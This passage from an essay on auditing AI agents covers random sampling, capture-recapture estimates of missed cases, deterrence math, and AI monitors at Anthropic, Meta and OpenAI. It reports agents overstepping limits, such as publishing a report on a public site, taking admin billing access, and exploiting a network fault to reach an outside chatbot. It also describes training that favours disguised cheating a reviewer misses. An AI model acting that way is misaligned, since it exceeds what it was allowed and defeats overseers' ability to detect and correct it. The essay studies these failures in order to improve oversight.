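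The 14 comes from the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers blocked. Programmers checking their own agents might do better, but many of them stop checking. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

Asking a person for approval still makes sense when the actions are few, hard to undo and dependent on what the user wants. Claude Code's auto mode still leaves some decisions to the user. Its classifier should never approve sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

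Showing reviewers only the actions a classifier flags takes little of their time and catches a lot, but it can't measure what the classifier misses. Two companies could have identical review queues, each with 490 flags a day, of which 90 are dangerous, even if one company's classifier missed 10 dangerous actions (catching 90% of them) and the other's missed 900 (catching about 9%). Reviewers couldn't find out which company they were at by reading the queue more carefully, because none of the missed actions are in it.

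With 100 random reviews a day, the company with 900 misses would find about six in the first week, while the company with 10 would usually go months without finding one.

### Three thousand reviews, if reviewers never miss

If a share r of the passed actions are bad, the chance that n random reviews include none of them is (1 − r)^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the company needs to bring that down to 5%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000:

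0.999^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

Reviewing about 3,000 actions at five minutes each takes about 250 hours. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of actions, which is why Medicare can learn something about a billion claims from a random sample of 37,500.

But this calculation assumes a reviewer who recognises every bad action. A reviewer who catches half of them finds only one per 2,000 cases on average, so the number of reviews needed rises to about 5,990. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the number is about 22,000. An organisation can estimate its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors among the cases.

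Reviewers also reject good work, as METR's maintainers sometimes did. If they wrongly object to 1% of harmless actions, 3,000 reviews will produce about 30 false alarms alongside the three real finds. Someone then has to review all 33 again.

Finding one bad action doesn't show how common bad actions are. Even if reviewers make no mistakes, finding three in 3,000 reviews is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340.

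A sample with no dangerous actions also limits how many the classifier is likely to be missing. If reviewers check n passed actions and find none, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous actions is about 3/n, because a higher rate would leave less than a 5% chance of finding none, and ln(20) is about 3. If the company in the table reviewed 100 passed actions a day for 30 days and found nothing, it could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1 in 1,000 was dangerous. That still allows 100 misses a day, so the classifier might be catching only 90 of every 190 dangerous actions, or 47%. If reviewers catch only half of the dangerous actions they see, the bound doubles to 200 misses a day and the catch rate could be as low as 31%. These guarantees are weak, but reviewing only flagged actions would put no limit on the number of misses.

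Reviewers can find more bad actions in the same number of hours by sampling risky actions more heavily. Suppose a million passed actions include 1,000 bad ones, and 900 of those are among the 100,000 actions that touch outside systems. A random sample of 3,000 from the full million would find about three bad actions. If reviewers instead drew 2,000 at random from the risky group and 1,000 from the rest, they would find about 18. However, they would learn less about the rest. Even if they found no bad actions in that sample of 1,000, there could still be up to 2,700 among the other 900,000, where they don't expect problems.

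Human reviewers can't check enough sampled actions to rule out very rare disasters. Showing that fewer than one action in a million is catastrophic would take 3 million reviews that find no catastrophe, or about 125 years of one person's work. A developer worried about such events therefore has to limit what the agent is able to do.

### Counting what two detectors both missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, putting them back, and seeing what share of a later catch has marks. In the same way, the overlap between the cases two detectors flag can give an estimate of how many both missed, without a random audit.

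Anthropic's permission experiment makes a good test because the researchers knew the true number of dangerous commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them, and the testers blocked 137 of those 937, or 14.6%. If the testers also caught 14.6% of all the dangerous commands, then their 143 blocks imply a total of

937 × 143 / 137 ≈ 978

Together, the testers and the classifier blocked 943 dangerous commands, so the estimate implies that 35 got past both. There were actually 1,053 dangerous commands, and 110 got past both.

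The formula gave the wrong total because it assumes that people could spot the commands the classifier allowed as easily as the ones it blocked. The allowed commands were harder to spot, and the testers caught only 6 of them. They would have had to catch 17 for the formula to give the right total. When two detectors miss the same kinds of cases, the cases they catch overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low.

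Detectors that specialise in different cases cause the opposite error. If one is good at spotting stolen passwords and the other at deleted files, they will rarely catch the same case, and the formula will overestimate the total. A company that uses this method on live traffic doesn't know how its detectors' mistakes are related, so it needs at least a small random audit to check the estimate.

### How often to inspect the roof

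Audits can also prevent bad cases, as they did when hospitals stopped making admissions that Medicare's auditors might question. The amount of auditing needed to deter cheating depends on what the cheater stands to gain or lose.

Take the roofer who bills $8,000 for gutters that nobody installed. If nobody finds out, he gains G = $8,000. If the company catches him, he returns the money and pays a penalty of F = $24,000. With p as the chance of detection, cheating pays on average as long as (1 − p)G is more than pF. It stops paying once

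p > G / (G + F) = 8,000 / 32,000 = 25%

If inspectors recognise only half of the false jobs they visit, the company has to inspect half of all jobs to reach a 25% chance of detection. A penalty of $152,000 would lower the break-even chance of detection to 5% and the required inspection rate to 10%.

When the only consequence is giving the money back, F is zero and the required chance of detection is 100%. Medicare Advantage insurers were close to that position when CMS reclaimed only the overpayments it found in its samples. Applying a sample's error rate to more of a plan's members has much the same effect as checking more of them.

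Large penalties reduce the need for inspections, but honest people pay them too when a reviewer makes a mistake, as thousands did in Michigan. A roofer with no assets can't pay $152,000 anyway. The calculation also assumes that he knows roughly how likely he is to be caught and cares about that risk.

#### Does the sum work for a trained model?

An AI agent can't pay a fine, but a similar sum applies while a developer is training it. In reinforcement learning, the developer has a model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. Say a pass scores 1, a failure 0, and a cheat that a reviewer catches −F. Cheating always passes unless someone catches it, and honest work passes a share h of the time. Honest work then scores better on average if

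p > (1 − h) / (1 + F)

With a penalty of 1, the reviewer has to catch more than 5% of cheats on tasks where honest work passes 90% of the time, but more than 40% where it passes 20% of the time. In Vaid's experiments, correct code could never pass the visible tests, so the reviewer would have to catch more than 50%. A developer using audits this way should therefore concentrate them on tasks the model rarely passes with honest work.

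Training adjusts the model's behavior without requiring it to calculate these odds or try to avoid the penalty. But training favors whatever gets past the reviewer, including more discreet cheating. Suppose a reviewer examines every attempt and catches 90% of obvious cheats but 10% of disguised ones. With the same penalty of 1, an obvious cheat scores −0.8 on average, honest work on a hard task 0.2, and a disguised cheat 0.8. Training would drive out the obvious cheats, and the reviewer would report fewer and fewer problems while disguised cheating grew.

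That is a reason for developers to use at least some audit results only to repair tasks and tests, without penalising the attempt that revealed the problem. It also explains why a model's candour is useful. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't, and OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor, both in training and before release.

After training, a deployed agent loses nothing when someone catches it. It may still respond to signs of what its overseers accept, but Vaid's agents did not behave like the roofer, since many of them copied cheats labelled "rejected". Deterrence applies more directly to the people involved, such as a developer who tunes a model to pass a safety test.

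### Can a language model be the reviewer?

The contrast between fixed rules and human judgment seems outdated when a language model can read the whole record. Anthropic describes three actions that its classifier stopped inside the company. In one, an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone had asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier could block either action by comparing it with the request, so nobody had to write a rule about billing roles.

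These reviewers also improve when they get more information. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into real records of coding work, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic never saw, the updated classifier caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. So at least part of the weakness was missing context, which a company can supply without hiring anyone.

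Evidence from content moderation is more mixed. Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta employees told the Guardian the company's AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't, while the remaining staff work in "skeleton teams". Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while results in Slovak or Somali get worse. In March, Meta reported that its AI made over 60% fewer mistakes on posts about paid sex, a much larger margin, which fits the suspicion that those posts were an easy case.

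A language model that reviews an agent may share the agent's errors. The two may come from the same company and have learned from much of the same text, so an argument that misled the agent could mislead the reviewer too. Adding a second reviewing model may not help, and it can produce false confidence. Suppose there are 1,000 bad cases, and 200 of them look fine to any model of this type. Each of two models independently catches 90% of the other 800, so each finds 720 cases, and 648 of these are found by both. The company could estimate the total number of bad cases by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap, which gives 720 × 720 / 648 = 800. Since the models found 792 between them, the company would conclude that it had missed 8 bad cases, when it had missed 208.

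People also share blind spots, as the permission experiment showed, so replacing the second model with a person may not help. But a person with different training or sources of information is more likely to make different mistakes. Physicians' judgments of chest X-rays added a good deal even when several models agreed. NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, expects AI analysis of agents' records to become more valuable and calls for more work on its reliability.

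A reviewer that reads only the record also can't tell whether anybody installed the gutters. This gap is narrowing, since an AI reviewer can request a photograph, and one with a phone line could call the building manager. The gap is widest where checking requires an unannounced visit, or where an informant will talk only to a person they trust.

Changing the rule itself also requires authority. A language model could probably have recognised the Colombian police cartoon as satire, and it could have recommended deleting the entry from Meta's image bank, but it would have needed permission to delete it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a larger decision of this kind. Limited use inside the company of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and wrote new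 tests. A model could have proposed both steps, but a company's managers are accountable for shutting off a product or leaving it on. They could delegate that authority to a model, but would then face the same choice about how to audit its decisions.

The old contrast between rules and human discretion is already weak when the task is to judge what is in a record, and models do some of these tasks better than people. People are still needed to find facts missing from the record, decide what a rule is for, and check the models against cases whose answers someone has established independently.

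### Meta's instant decisions

Meta staff used to examine new features for risks to privacy, children and public debate before launch. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), published by the broadcaster NPR, reported that the company intended to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" listing the risks and requirements. The team would then verify for itself that it had met the requirements.

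Some projects would still get a manual review, but usually only if the product team asked for one. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, but internal documents showed it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

The questionnaire, like a medical claim, is weak because the party that wants approval supplies the data. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that product teams are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

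In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation. According to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later, while people would still review new or high-risk products. Protti (2026), Meta's compliance chief, writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually does a first pass and experts double-check it, in a culture where manual processes are "the fallback — not the default".

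Double-checking could mean that an expert confirms every result with the AI's answer already on the screen, which raises a concern about automation bias. It could also mean that experts examine a random sample from scratch, which would let Meta measure what the AI misses. Protti says Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year but gives no audit rate or error rate. If there were 30,000 reviews and AI handled 90% of them, auditing 3,000 of the AI's reviews at half a day each would take about six people working full time. Meta could afford that, and the audit would probably expose a serious fault that occurred once in 1,000 approvals, if the auditors could recognise it.

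### OpenAI's gates and its stop button

OpenAI uses formal human review for a few large decisions and leaves most individual actions to software. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before it is released to the public. An internal safety group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

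OpenAI also wants documents of this kind earlier in the process. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, though the company calls that standard aspirational.

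Between these gates, agents in training take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Software monitors them instead. On 20 September, for example, an agent exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours.

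The delay came after both the software and the person had detected something. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The automatic stop resembles an exchange's price bands, where software halts trading and people work out the reason afterwards. A mistaken halt wastes some computing time, but that is a minor loss compared with leaving an agent uncontained for an afternoon.

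OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent internally to use a tool that judges risky actions and sends them back to the user. Once a model is public, AI agents and people investigate past activity together and can connect evidence from several accounts, which a reviewer of one conversation could not do. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment, which is a form of planted test.

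The safety reviews are limited by the evidence reviewers receive. A monitor that covers every action can still miss some kinds of action every time, and a committee that reads only its alerts won't see those misses, just as the company that looks only at flags won't. Reviewers would also need a random sample of what the monitors passed, preferably examined by someone whose own work isn't at stake.

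Outside researchers might do this review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. How much they can find depends on what they are allowed to access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

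### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, in credit scoring, and by public authorities to decide who gets essential benefits. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists oversight among the obligations, alongside accuracy, record-keeping and monitoring. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

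The duty does not apply yet. An amending law moved its start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). VdA gives the start date for high-risk AI built into products as 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding agent generally falls outside the high-risk list, even if it can delete a company's files.

A reviewer's signature is not enough to satisfy Article 14. Cigna's doctors signed refusals in 1.2 seconds, too little time to understand or question them. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because ChatGPT's errors misled even some physicians trained on AI. A benefits agency could show a regulator a trained caseworker with an override button and still catch wrongful refusals no better than Michigan did. More convincing evidence would be the share of planted errors the caseworker catches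 and a full review of randomly chosen claims, both paid and refused.
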